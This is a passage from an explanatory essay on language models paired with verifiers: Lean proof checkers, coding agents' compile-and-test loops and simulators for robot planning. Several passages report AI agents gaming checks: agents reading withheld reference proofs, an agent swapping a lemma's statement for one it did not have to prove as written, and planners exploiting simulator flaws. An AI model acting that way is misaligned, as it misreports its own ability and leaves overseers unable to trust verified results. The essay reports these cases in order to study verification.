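The haulage firm's planner can follow its model perfectly and still send a truck over a weak bridge, because the model can be wrong about the roads. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem. Once mathematicians have fixed their axioms and definitions, a program can check a proof against them without any information about the physical world. Software comes close, since a developer can run a program and see what it does. Hybrid systems have had some of their largest successes in these two fields.

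### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker is a program that verifies mathematical arguments written in a formal language. Most recent systems use one called Lean, together with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. In Lean, the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even can look like this:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
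  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state that the sum of two even natural numbers is even. The other three lines are the proof, and each is a *tactic*, a command that changes what remains to be proved. The first tactic produces a number `m` with `a = m + m`, and the second does the same for `b` and `n`. The last gives `m + n` as half of the sum and uses `omega`, a tactic for simple equations between whole numbers, to do the arithmetic.

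A language model works with Lean in a generate-and-test loop:

1. A person or a model writes the formal statement.
2. The language model proposes a tactic or a whole proof.
3. Lean runs the proposal and returns either an error or the goals that remain.
4. The model revises its proposal.
5. When no goals remain, Lean's *kernel* checks the finished proof.

If the model had proposed `m` as half the sum, Lean would have reported that `omega` could not prove `a + b = m + m`, which strongly suggests that `n` is missing.

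The guarantee depends on the kernel, which is a small program. Tactics can be long and buggy, but each must produce a piece of a complete logical derivation, which the kernel then checks. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that users therefore don't have to trust the tactics. Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, so the systems below count a theorem as proved only if no `sorry` remains.

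Like most step checkers, Lean checks only whether a step is legal. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, point out that the harm from a poor choice of intermediate results may appear only many steps later.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, pairs a language model with a rule engine for plane geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the model from scratch on 100 million theorems and proofs that a program had generated. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

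1. The engine applies its rules to the given facts until it reaches the claim or finds nothing new. Here it finds nothing new.
2. The language model adds a point, D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they match, and the angles at B and C are equal.

The loop repeats on harder problems. The solution to a problem from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, used three added points. The engine makes all the deductions, so a useless point wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

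Trinh and colleagues tested several systems on 30 IMO problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, writing proofs in prose | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| Rule engine alone | 14 |
| Rule engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rule engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine alone solved 14 problems, and adding the trained model raised that to 25. Without the component that Trinh and colleagues had added for algebra with angles, ratios and distances, the engine solved only 7. GPT-4 in place of the trained model added only one problem, so the gain depended on a model trained for this job. The model had little to add on a broader set of 231 mostly easier problems, where the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry 98.7%.

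The rule engine also limits what the system can attempt. Its language could express 75% of the IMO geometry problems that Trinh and colleagues considered, and it couldn't express geometric inequalities.

### AlphaProof and the systems that followed

Lean can express nearly all of mathematics, so a prover built on it avoids this limit but has far more possible steps to search. AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, uses a network that reads Lean's current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and spends more time on the promising branches.

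*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, including the hardest of the contest. A successor of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. But experts had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, and the computation took days, while contestants get nine hours.

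AlphaProof needed long special training, whereas more recent systems give ordinary language models better supporting software. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) has Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro draft an argument in prose, translate it into Lean and revise it after each error. If this fails, the model proposes smaller theorems, called lemmas, and Lean checks that they would imply the goal. A second model call judges whether the lemmas are easier to prove than the goal. The system then works on each lemma in the same way and stores proved lemmas for reuse.

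Gemini alone proved none of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam Competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, in 128 attempts at each. With LEAP, it proved all 12. Lean checked the proofs in both cases, so the gain came from feedback and from splitting the problems rather than from filtering finished proofs.

Progress on PutnamBench, a set of 672 past Putnam problems that people stated in Lean by hand, has been just as fast. In July 2024, one of its creators announced that the methods they tested could solve only 1 of the 640 Lean problems it then held (Tsoukalas, 2024). In published results collected by Ganguly and colleagues, ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved about 50% in mid-2025 and its successor about 88% that December. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence claimed on its *Aleph prover* page that the prover had solved all 672, taking an average of about six hours and costing $74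 per problem, or roughly $50,000 in total.

Ganguly and colleagues reached 669 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and no extra training. They report that the live leaderboard stood at 100% in October 2026, both when the formal statement includes the answer and when the system must find it. The distinction matters because a supplied answer can be a large hint. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) count 340 problems in an earlier version of PutnamBench that ask for an answer.

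The problems are public, so language models may have seen prose solutions during training. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports accepted proofs of all 672 problems with Claude Opus 5, and it also confirms that agents accessed the withheld reference proofs in some cases. The resulting proofs are still valid, but they are not evidence that the agent could have found them on its own. Most accepted proofs took several rounds with the checker, with a median of seven compilations and a maximum of 56.

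Newer tests use harder theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 results from a leading research journal, all of which already had published proofs. By 2 October 2026, automatic provers had proved 40 of them in Lean.

### Open problems and OpenAI's manuscripts

Lean systems have also solved some previously unsolved problems. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9 of 353 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (about 3%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences (about 9%). The problems vary enormously in difficulty.

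In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems. According to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the arguments, people then wrote them up with its help, and the model formalized them only after that. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no `sorry`.

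On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, selected from an unreleased model's work on roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts claim results on famous questions, including the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions. Coverage was higher in theoretical computer science, where *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 99 of 121 problems had a complete Lean proof.

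Corrections began within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

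Infobae also collected mathematicians' opinions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about the majority that had no Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so poor that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. The advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

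Chen and colleagues' Turing Agent, which runs on DeepSeek's models, has provided some independent confirmation by completing Lean proofs for three of the 22 unfinished computer science problems. The hardest, about how suddenly random logic puzzles become unsolvable, needed 108 verified intermediate results. Another of the three proofs does not establish the manuscript's full result, which concerns number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself often enough gives 0. Turing Agent proved the corresponding theorem for characteristic zero, where this never happens, and relied on a theorem that OpenAI had already formalized.

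### What the guarantee covers

A kernel's verdict applies to the formal statement, whatever the mathematician meant by the question. Liu and colleagues give a small example. An olympiad problem asks for all real numbers *x* that satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sqrt{3-x}-\sqrt{x+1}}>\frac{1}{2}$$

The inequality's solution is every *x* from −1 up to, but not including, 1 − √127/32. In a widely used benchmark, the prover had to show only that any solution lies within a given range, not that every number in the range is a solution. By that standard, one could also prove that "any solution lies between −1 and 3", simply because 3 − *x* and *x* + 1 cannot be negative. The benchmark's version also has one fewer square root, which makes it a different inequality with a different answer.

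*LeanReviewBench* (2026) points to one of OpenAI's manuscripts that requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape assembled from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits this requirement, as its documentation states. Omitting such a condition strengthens a theorem about every two-dimensional complex, but it weakens a theorem that one exists, because the complex supplied by the proof could then have the wrong dimension.

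The most prominent dispute is over OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved a case of a prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that parts of the announced proof do not match the corresponding Lean versions.

Several groups have measured how often formal statements go wrong.

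| Statements | Who wrote them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* | Experts, with review | 11 (22%) |
| 244 miniF2F contest problems | Experts | about 15 (6%) |
| 149 FIMO olympiad problems | Experts | about 20 (13%) |
| 3,604 statements in the FormalConjectures collection | Contributors to a shared repository | 511 fixes merged (at most 14% of statements) |
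| 143 computer science theorems | Turing Agent, with two language models | 38% and 43% failed |

These are only the errors that somebody noticed, so the true rates may be higher. In the last row, 97% to 99% of the statements compiled, so compiling in Lean was a poor guide to their meaning. The judge there was another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which could be wrong. Claude Code, a general coding agent, did considerably worse than Turing Agent with the same models.

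As with PDDL files, errors that make the task easier are the hardest to notice. One remedy is to have the prover also try to disprove each statement, as Ganguly and colleagues do, but this catches only false statements.

If a trusted formal version of a theorem exists, a program can check a new version by trying to prove each from the other. Chen and colleagues caution that a failure may mean only that the search was too short. Usually no trusted version exists, and someone has to compare the Lean code with the original text. The researchers found the *Annals* errors by running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as auditors and checking the findings themselves. The audits also found seven published theorems that were false as printed, mostly because trivial assumptions were missing.

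In Zhang and colleagues' LeanMarathon, one agent compares each target theorem with its source and can report a mismatch but not edit anything. Other agents start proving only after the targets pass this check. The system formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total.

An agent can also change the statement it is supposed to prove. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. One agent couldn't prove a lemma and replaced its statement with a stronger one that was impossible to prove. A mathematician noticed, and people found three similar errors, all after the fact. Ganguly and colleagues prevent such changes by freezing the statement, so that the prover can edit only the proof.

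People only have to read a formalization's main statement and the definitions behind it, because the kernel checks the proofs. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, *LeanReviewBench* reports that a tool narrowed 227 linked items to 14 that needed review.

### The run-and-fix loop

Most programmers meet the same kind of loop without a proof checker. A coding agent is a language model whose harness lets it read and edit files and run commands. It works roughly as follows:

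1. The agent reads the request and the relevant files, then edits the code.
2. The compiler translates the code into a runnable program or reports errors, usually with line numbers.
3. The agent fixes these errors and compiles again.
4. It runs the tests, each of which feeds the program an input and compares the result with the expected one.
5. It reads the failures and goes back to editing until every test passes or the budget runs out.

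The compiler acts as a hard critic that checks form, and the tests check behaviour.

Bun is a program for running JavaScript. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's port of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Reading that many lines at one per second would take about 149 hours, so one person could hardly have reviewed them all carefully, and confidence in the result has to come mostly from the compiler and the tests.

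Porting a program suits this loop unusually well. The old program already defines the correct behaviour, so its tests can be reused, and if the new version is in Rust, the compiler rejects many memory errors. Tests that pass on both versions show only that the versions agree on the tested inputs, and a faithful port also keeps any bugs the tests never caught. A new product is harder to check because someone first has to decide what its tests should expect.

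### Tests and proofs about code

If a bug affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Programmers improve these odds by deliberately testing unusual inputs, but they have to think of those inputs first.

A common piece of code finds the middle of a list by adding the first and last positions and halving the sum. If the positions are 32-bit numbers, the sum can exceed the largest value they can hold, about 4.3 billion. This happens only for lists of more than two billion items, so ordinary tests pass. A formal proof of the code requires showing that the sum fits, which exposes the problem.

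Provers have become good at such tasks. When VERINA, a benchmark of 189 verified-programming tasks, appeared in 2025, the best score was 4.9%. Later that year, the company Harmonic reported proofs for 84.7% of the tasks. Ganguly and colleagues' system, EasyProver, has now proved or refuted all 189. It also resolved 597 of 600 conditions from the NTP4VC benchmark, proving 588 and refuting 9, where earlier provers had managed at most 3%. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in another benchmark about Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

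Proving properties of code is harder when the code wasn't written with verification in mind. Ganguly and colleagues had a language model write Rust solutions to programming puzzles, then translated them into Lean. They kept the 2,045 programs that passed their tests and gave matching outputs in both languages. A separate agent wrote properties that the programs should satisfy, and EasyProver had 30 minutes to prove each property in a sample of 2,000. Although the programs were short and had passed their tests, it proved only 52.7% of the properties. The rate ranged from 84.1% for statements about edge cases to 31.0% for full contracts, which describe what a program requires and guarantees. The unproved properties may be false or merely hard to prove.

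A proof about code, like one in mathematics, can be valid even if the statement it proves leaves out something important. If a specification requires only that a sorting function return a list in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean would accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The benchmark supplied the specifications for the VeriContest proofs, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how well the method works when someone has to write them from scratch.

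### Proofs in prose, without a checker

Language models can also write proofs in English, and for a while they found this easier than writing formal proofs. Kung and colleagues cite expert gradings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose proofs on 60 olympiad-style problems, which gave it 55.2% on the basic half and 17.6% on the advanced half. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing each Lean proof in one go, solved 20.0% and 3.3%, even with 128 attempts per problem. Giving it a correct prose proof to translate didn't raise these figures. LEAP's loop of feedback and splitting raised them to 83.3% and 56.7%, well above the older model's prose scores.

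In frontier research, proof checkers have often been used only after a discovery. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. Lean can make such arguments much easier to trust, though it may have contributed little to finding them.

The value of a proof checker depends on how often unchecked proofs are wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applied OSVerify, which reviews prose using language models and no proof checker, to 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and experts confirmed the mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that the main conclusions survived revision. So the model usually reached the right result through an argument that contained a mistake, which is hard for a reader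 to detect.

The same success shows that review in prose can work, but a clean review is weak evidence that a proof is correct. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof.

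## Can simulators make up for a robot's lack of physical understanding?

Robots are a harder test of the hybrid reply than mathematics or software because a robot's verifier, unlike a proof checker, has to predict physical events, such as what happens when metal fingers close on an egg. Robots also bear most directly on LeCun's argument, because he exempts coding and mathematics from it.

### Task planning and motion planning

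Roboticists split planning into two problems. *Task planning* decides which actions to take and in what order, such as opening a cupboard before reaching for a mug. *Motion planning* finds an arm movement that carries out one of these actions without hitting anything.

Suppose a mug stands behind a jug on a shelf. The plan "pick up the mug, put it on the table" is valid under rules like those of the block puzzle, which require only an empty hand and nothing on top of the mug. But if the open gripper is 12 cm wide and the gap beside the jug is 8 cm, the robot has to move the jug first. A programmer could add a rule about objects in the way, but whether the jug is in the way depends on its exact shape, the arm's joints and the angle of approach, which are hard to write as simple facts in PDDL.

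Motion planning alone isn't enough either, because a planner that checks only reach and collisions would accept a path that tips a full mug upside down.

*Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (2026) notes that many planners built on language models treat coordinates as mere text, so their commands can be logical but physically impossible.

### One instruction, from request to robot

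Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put an apple in a bowl, and a jug stands between the arm and the apple. Published systems include different steps, but a full pipeline could work like this:

1. A camera and recognition software list the objects on the table, with their positions and sizes.
2. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, proposes a sequence of skills: pick up the apple, then place it in the bowl. A skill is a ready-made routine for one short movement.
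3. A geometric planner checks that the arm can reach the apple and looks for a clear path. The direct path would hit the jug, so the planner adds waypoints that lead over it.
4. A simulator runs the whole sequence, including the moment of contact. In the simulation, the apple lands on the bowl's rim and rolls off.
5. The failure goes back to the model as text, for example "apple released 4 cm left of the bowl's centre, now on the table". The model moves the release point, and steps 3 and 4 start again.
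6. The robot carries out the corrected sequence while the camera checks the result of each skill.

*Goal-Oriented Communications for Physical AI* (2026) uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real scene, for step 3, checking for collisions between the gripper and the objects. The system also has a check like the one in step 6. If an apple hasn't moved after a pick command, the language model infers that the grasp failed and issues another pick command.

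The text in step 5 can be a short remark or a set of measurements. A judge in *Language Movement Primitives* (2026) returns comments such as "too high, you missed the sponge".

### Early systems

The best-known early systems had only some of these steps. SayCan (2022) had a language model rate the relevance of each skill on a fixed list, and combined this rating with a learned estimate of whether the robot could carry out the skill at that moment. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that SayCan couldn't do tasks that required other skills. LLM+P (2023) translated the request into a formal description and left the planning to a classical planner. In Code as Policies, the language model wrote programs that called perception and control functions, so the robot could react to what its camera saw. According to *Physical AI*, the reliability of such programs depends on the functions available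 and on explicit checks of each action's preconditions.

Text2Motion added a check on the geometry of whole sequences of skills, because a skill can succeed and still spoil a later one. For example, a robot may pick up a hook at a point from which it can't use the hook to pull a box closer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes planners in the style of SayCan as "myopic" because they lack this check. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) explains that when none of Text2Motion's candidate sequences was feasible, the system went back to choosing one action at a time. The language model then got geometric feedback while it was planning.

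### Checking the order of actions

Two systems from 2026 check the task plan but not the physics. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of models that reason before they answer, which sometimes find a valid plan and then replace it with an invalid one. In an elevator domain, the paper's largest model had found a valid plan in 84.4% of the problems it went on to fail.

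SafeInferCom checks plans while the model is still reasoning. It looks for words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. At up to 20 of these points, it pauses the model, has it write out its plan so far, and sends that plan to VAL. If the plan is valid, the system returns it and stops. If the plan is legal but unfinished, the model continues. If a step is illegal, the system inserts VAL's error message into the model's reasoning. If the same error appears three times in a row, the system tells the model to rethink its approach.

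Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 problems from five PDDL domains. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 82.8% on its own and 93.2% with SafeInferCom. With up to three rounds of feedback on its finished plans instead, it solved 92.6%, and with both methods it solved 98.4%. A model with 7 billion parameters improved only from 10.4% to 14.2%, so a weak proposer limits this loop too. Fast Downward solved all 500 problems.

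Classical planners are less convenient in VirtualHome, a simulated household that has a plan checker but no ready-made planner. There a model with 14 billion parameters went from 20% to 59%. None of these figures comes from a physical robot. Xu and colleagues used a real arm only for a demonstration and reported no success rate for it, and they say their guarantee doesn't cover errors in perception or execution.

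*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VIRF, a system built to prevent household accidents. Its verifier combines safety rules, written in formal logic, with a description of the scene. If a plan heats a metal pot in a microwave, the verifier rejects the plan and returns the reason it is dangerous. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, 0% of VIRF's plans carried out a hazardous action, compared with 11.9% for a planner without the verifier. VIRF also met more of the goals, 77.3% compared with 56.8%.

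Much of VIRF's performance came from the verifier's explanations. With a verifier that rejected plans without explaining why, the hazard rate was also 0%, but the system met only 63.4% of the goals and refused 33.0% of the safe tasks, compared with 20.2% for VIRF. However, VIRF failed to reject 12.1% of the inherently unsafe tasks.

The 0% hazard rate depends on which safety rules the verifier uses. Wu and colleagues had a language model draft some of the rules from safety documents, and an expert checked each draft. With only these rules, 11.0% of the plans were still hazardous, almost as many as with no verifier. With only the manually written rules, 1.0% were.

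The 0% result also depends on a scene description that people had checked by hand. VIRF's perception system was 76.3% accurate in a separate test on 30 scenes, and if it missed a bottle of bleach, the verifier couldn't take the bottle into account. All the results come from simulation, and Wu and colleagues leave friction and other continuous physics to future work.

### A learned world model as the verifier

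The world model in a verifier can also be a neural network that has learned from examples how actions change a scene. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) attaches such a network to GPT-4o. The network predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of every pixel, much like the abstract predictions LeCun favours. LeCun co-authored DINO-WM, one of the models it builds on. Here, though, the learned world model is a separate part that works with an ordinary vision-language model.

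GPT-4o proposes three plans, and the learned model predicts the scene after each step of each plan. A critic, also a neural network, then scores whether the predicted changes are consistent and whether the final scene meets the goal. The robot carries out the best plan that passes. If none passes, GPT-4o revises its proposals up to twice. If they still fail, the robot executes an unverified plan.

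Eze and Crick trained the learned model and the critic only on data from a digital twin, then tested the system on a low-cost robot arm with coloured blocks. The six tasks involved clearing blocks into a bin, placing one block beside another and stacking. All methods used the same skills and ran for ten episodes per task.

| Method | Correct plans | Skills that worked | Tasks completed | Time per planning call |
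|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 93.3% | 69.2% | 53.3% | 3.4 s |
| With a model that predicts images | 93.3% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 30.0 s |
| With an earlier compressed model | 95.0% | 73.0% | 61.7% | 28.4 s |
| Verify2Act | 100% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 24.0 s |

Better planning explains only a small part of Verify2Act's lead over GPT-4o alone. In 60 episodes, GPT-4o alone executed four wrong plans and completed 32 tasks, while Verify2Act executed no wrong plans and completed 50 tasks. Avoiding wrong plans can therefore account for at most four of the 18 extra successes. The others came from the same skills working more often. The critic may have favoured plans that were easier to carry out, but chance may also have played a part. With the image-predicting model, the share of correct plans was the same as with GPT-4o alone, but the skills worked eight points less often.

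Unlike VAL, a learned verifier doesn't guarantee that the plans it accepts are correct, even according to its own model. In a simulated task where a robot sorts a clutter of nuts, only 61.8% of the plans accepted by Verify2Act's critic succeeded. The system was still useful, completing 58% of the episodes compared with 17% for GPT-4o alone.

### Building a simulator from a photograph

People usually have to build a digital twin before a robot can use it, but software now does much of this work. *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single image that also records depth. Vision software separates the objects and reconstructs their shapes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then estimates properties such as mass and friction from the objects' appearance, and chooses a physics program according to whether they are rigid, stiff or soft. Gemini also proposes ten sequences of actions and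 revises them up to three times using the simulated result of each.

The tests covered seven tasks with a real arm, ten trials each, including pushing a carton without toppling it, stacking bowls and bending a rope into a U. The full system succeeded in 50 of the 70 trials, with rates from 40% to 90% per task. When Gemini judged its own proposals without simulated runs, 10 trials succeeded. When random proposals replaced Gemini's, only 3 did, even with five times as many proposals. So the simulator helped a great deal, but only when the proposals were already roughly sensible.

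Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objectives as Policies*, leave fast decisions about the arm's movements to a controller instead of the language model. Their system also starts from a digital twin. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol divides the task into stages, each with quantities to minimize, such as the distance between an eraser and a box, and conditions for moving on. The controller then simulates 1,000 variations of the next 1.2 seconds of movement and combines them, giving the most weight to the best. It carries out the first 0.08 seconds of the result and repeats the process.

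If a simulated run fails, GPT-5.6 Sol gets a record of it, including positions, contacts and gripper width at six moments. In one trial, the robot had to put a blackboard eraser on a box and let go. After one failure, the model's revised program still rewarded the gripper in the last stage for holding the eraser, so the gripper never released it. The model then removed that reward and added a stage for the eraser to settle, and the next run succeeded.

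In simulation, with ten trials for each of four tasks, 65% of trials succeeded on the first run and 97.5% within five rounds of feedback. Lu and colleagues then took five programs per task that had worked in simulation and ran each twice on a real arm, with the objects in somewhat different places. Of these 40 runs, 32 succeeded.

### How much success is lost on real hardware

The eight failures illustrate the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens to a physical robot. Other studies have measured this gap for robots whose movements come from trained control programs or human demonstrations. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran several control programs on matching simulated and real episodes, and each did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The robot succeeded only in simulation in 57 pairs of episodes, and only in reality in 10.

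*Kinematic-Tactile Aligned Dexterous Retargeting with Contact Wrench Space Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a robot hand had to hold a cup filled with rice or beads. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) found no loss with a flexible, tendon-driven arm.

| What the robot did | Success in simulation | Success on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Four tabletop tasks, with programs chosen because they worked in simulation (*Objectives as Policies*) | 20 of 20 programs | 32 of 40 runs |
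| Putting one object in a bin, with the control program GR00T N1.7 (*SO-101 Bench*) | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Holding a filled cup, with the method ManipTrans | 43 of 60 | 0% |
| Grasping with a flexible arm | 73 of 100 | 16 of 21 |
| Pressing a switch with a flexible arm | 73 of 100 | 18 of 23 |

*SO-101 Bench* advises treating success in simulation as an upper limit on success in reality. The flexible arm is an exception, but its real-world gains of three and five points are too small to mean much with so few real trials. Losses in moving from simulation to reality range from none to complete failure, so it is hard to say how well a new simulator predicts real success before someone has tested its results on hardware.

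#### Where the gap comes from

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) identifies four sources:

- Simulated robots know exactly where every object is, while cameras are noisy.
- Real motors have slack and delays that simulators leave out.
- Simulators simplify contact, including friction and the way materials give under pressure.
- Real robots get into situations that never came up in training.

Most failures in *Objectives as Policies* were bad grasps, which Lu and colleagues attribute mainly to wrong friction estimates. The simulator predicted a firm grip on a 3D-printed cup, but the real cup slipped. Slipping was also the main problem in *PGDG* (2026), where a robot handled a cardboard object. The simulator treated the cardboard as rigid, but its surface compressed and its edges rounded off, which reduced friction and changed the direction of the forces.

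Wrong estimates of the scene can do as much harm as wrong physics. In the bin task, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot could easily knock it out of place.

A small calculation shows why friction is so important. A gripper with two fingers can hold an object of mass *m* if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where *N* is the force with which each finger presses, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the friction coefficient, which is higher for surfaces that grip well. Adami, Zudaire and colleagues (2026), in *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs*, had a robot measure such properties by touch. Its estimate for a bottle was 257 grams, against a true 254, and it measured the height of a table to within a millimetre. But in a separate test, it estimated the friction coefficient as 0.41 with a standard deviation of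 0.11. If that estimate applied to the fingers and the bottle, the gripper would need about 3.0 newtons per finger. If the true coefficient were 0.30, it would need about 4.2 newtons, and the bottle would slip out of a 3.0-newton grip. Pressing harder solves the problem for a bottle but may crush a paper cup.

#### Remedies

Measuring by touch improves the simulator. Adami and colleagues save time by having a vision-language model choose which properties to measure. Finding the mass of one object among three took 33 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for measuring everything. Their system works with rigid objects on a table and must be given their positions.

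*Domain randomization* trains a robot in many simulations with different values for properties such as friction and mass. Since the simulator will be wrong, this keeps the robot from relying on any one value. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares versions in which people, an automatic procedure or a language model set the ranges. A plan verifier could use the same idea by accepting a grasp only if it holds in every simulation with friction between 0.30 and 0.52, but it would then reject some grasps that would have worked in reality.

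Robots can also learn to recover. The control programs in *PGDG*, trained on data that includes physical contact, did better than a simpler alternative on all four real tasks, with 40 trials each. *PGDG* attributes this to recovery behaviour that copes with uncertain contact, since the mismatch between simulator and reality remained. Replanning from new camera images has a similar purpose. The controller in *Objectives as Policies* does this continuously, whereas SIMPACT normally carries out its chosen plan without using new images.

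### Why a perfect plan verifier is not enough

Even if a verifier never approved a wrong plan, the robot could still fail to carry the plan out. If skills fail independently, ten that each work 95% of the time will all succeed about 60% of the time. For the whole plan to succeed 95% of the time, each skill would have to work about 99.5% of the time. At Verify2Act's rate of 82.5%, all ten would succeed about 15% of the time.

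Retries help if the robot detects that a skill has failed and the failure hasn't ruined anything. The table shows the chance that all ten skills succeed when each works 95% of the time and the robot can retry a failed skill once.

| Failures the robot can notice and undo | Chance that all ten skills succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Half | 77% |
| All | 98% |

A robot can usually try again after missing an apple, but not after dropping an egg. Its software may also prevent it from retrying a step. In *Objectives as Policies*, the system can't return to an earlier stage once it has moved on, even if an eraser has since slipped out of the gripper.

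A robot also needs a verifier to notice failures, but comparing the real result with the intended one is often easier than predicting the result. For example, a robot doesn't need to estimate friction to see through its camera that an apple hasn't moved. For skills that are safe to repeat, checking the result may therefore help more than a better simulator.

### The three tests applied to robots

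The physical part of a robot's world model must pass the three tests for a component gap: it must exist or be possible to build, it must be reliable, and the language model must be able to use it.

Simulators can supply some of the missing physical understanding for rigid objects on a table, and software can build much of the simulation from one photograph. Simulation can also help with soft objects. SIMPACT shaped a rope correctly in 9 of 10 trials and Play-Doh in 8, but leaned a rigid box upright against another in only 4. The soft tasks were more forgiving, since a Play-Doh "square" counted even if one side was nearly 1.5 times as long as the other. A digital twin has to be rebuilt for every new scene, unlike a proof checker, which works for every theorem, and one photograph doesn't show the back of a cupboard. All the real-robot tests of planners described above took place on tabletops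 with a few objects, so they provide little evidence of how well the planners would work in a kitchen with people walking through it.

Language models have mostly made good use of simulators. Simulated runs raised SIMPACT from 10 successes to 50, and feedback from simulation corrected most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed programs. The speed of language models is also less of a problem than it seems. In *Objectives as Policies*, the language model only sets the goals, and the controller makes the rapid predictions. An outside part can therefore supply the kind of ability missing in the earlier example of a driver who can't judge distances, whom no outside device could help quickly enough.

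Reliability is the hardest requirement to meet, and it varies with what is being checked. Checks on the order of actions are reliable if the facts they use are correct. Checks on reach and collisions depend mostly on shapes and positions, which a robot can measure fairly well. For actions that involve contact, success in simulation is useful evidence but not a guarantee, since programs that had worked in simulation still failed in one of every five real runs. A planner that searches thousands of simulated movements may also find one that works only because of a flaw in the simulator (see the section on exploited verifiers).

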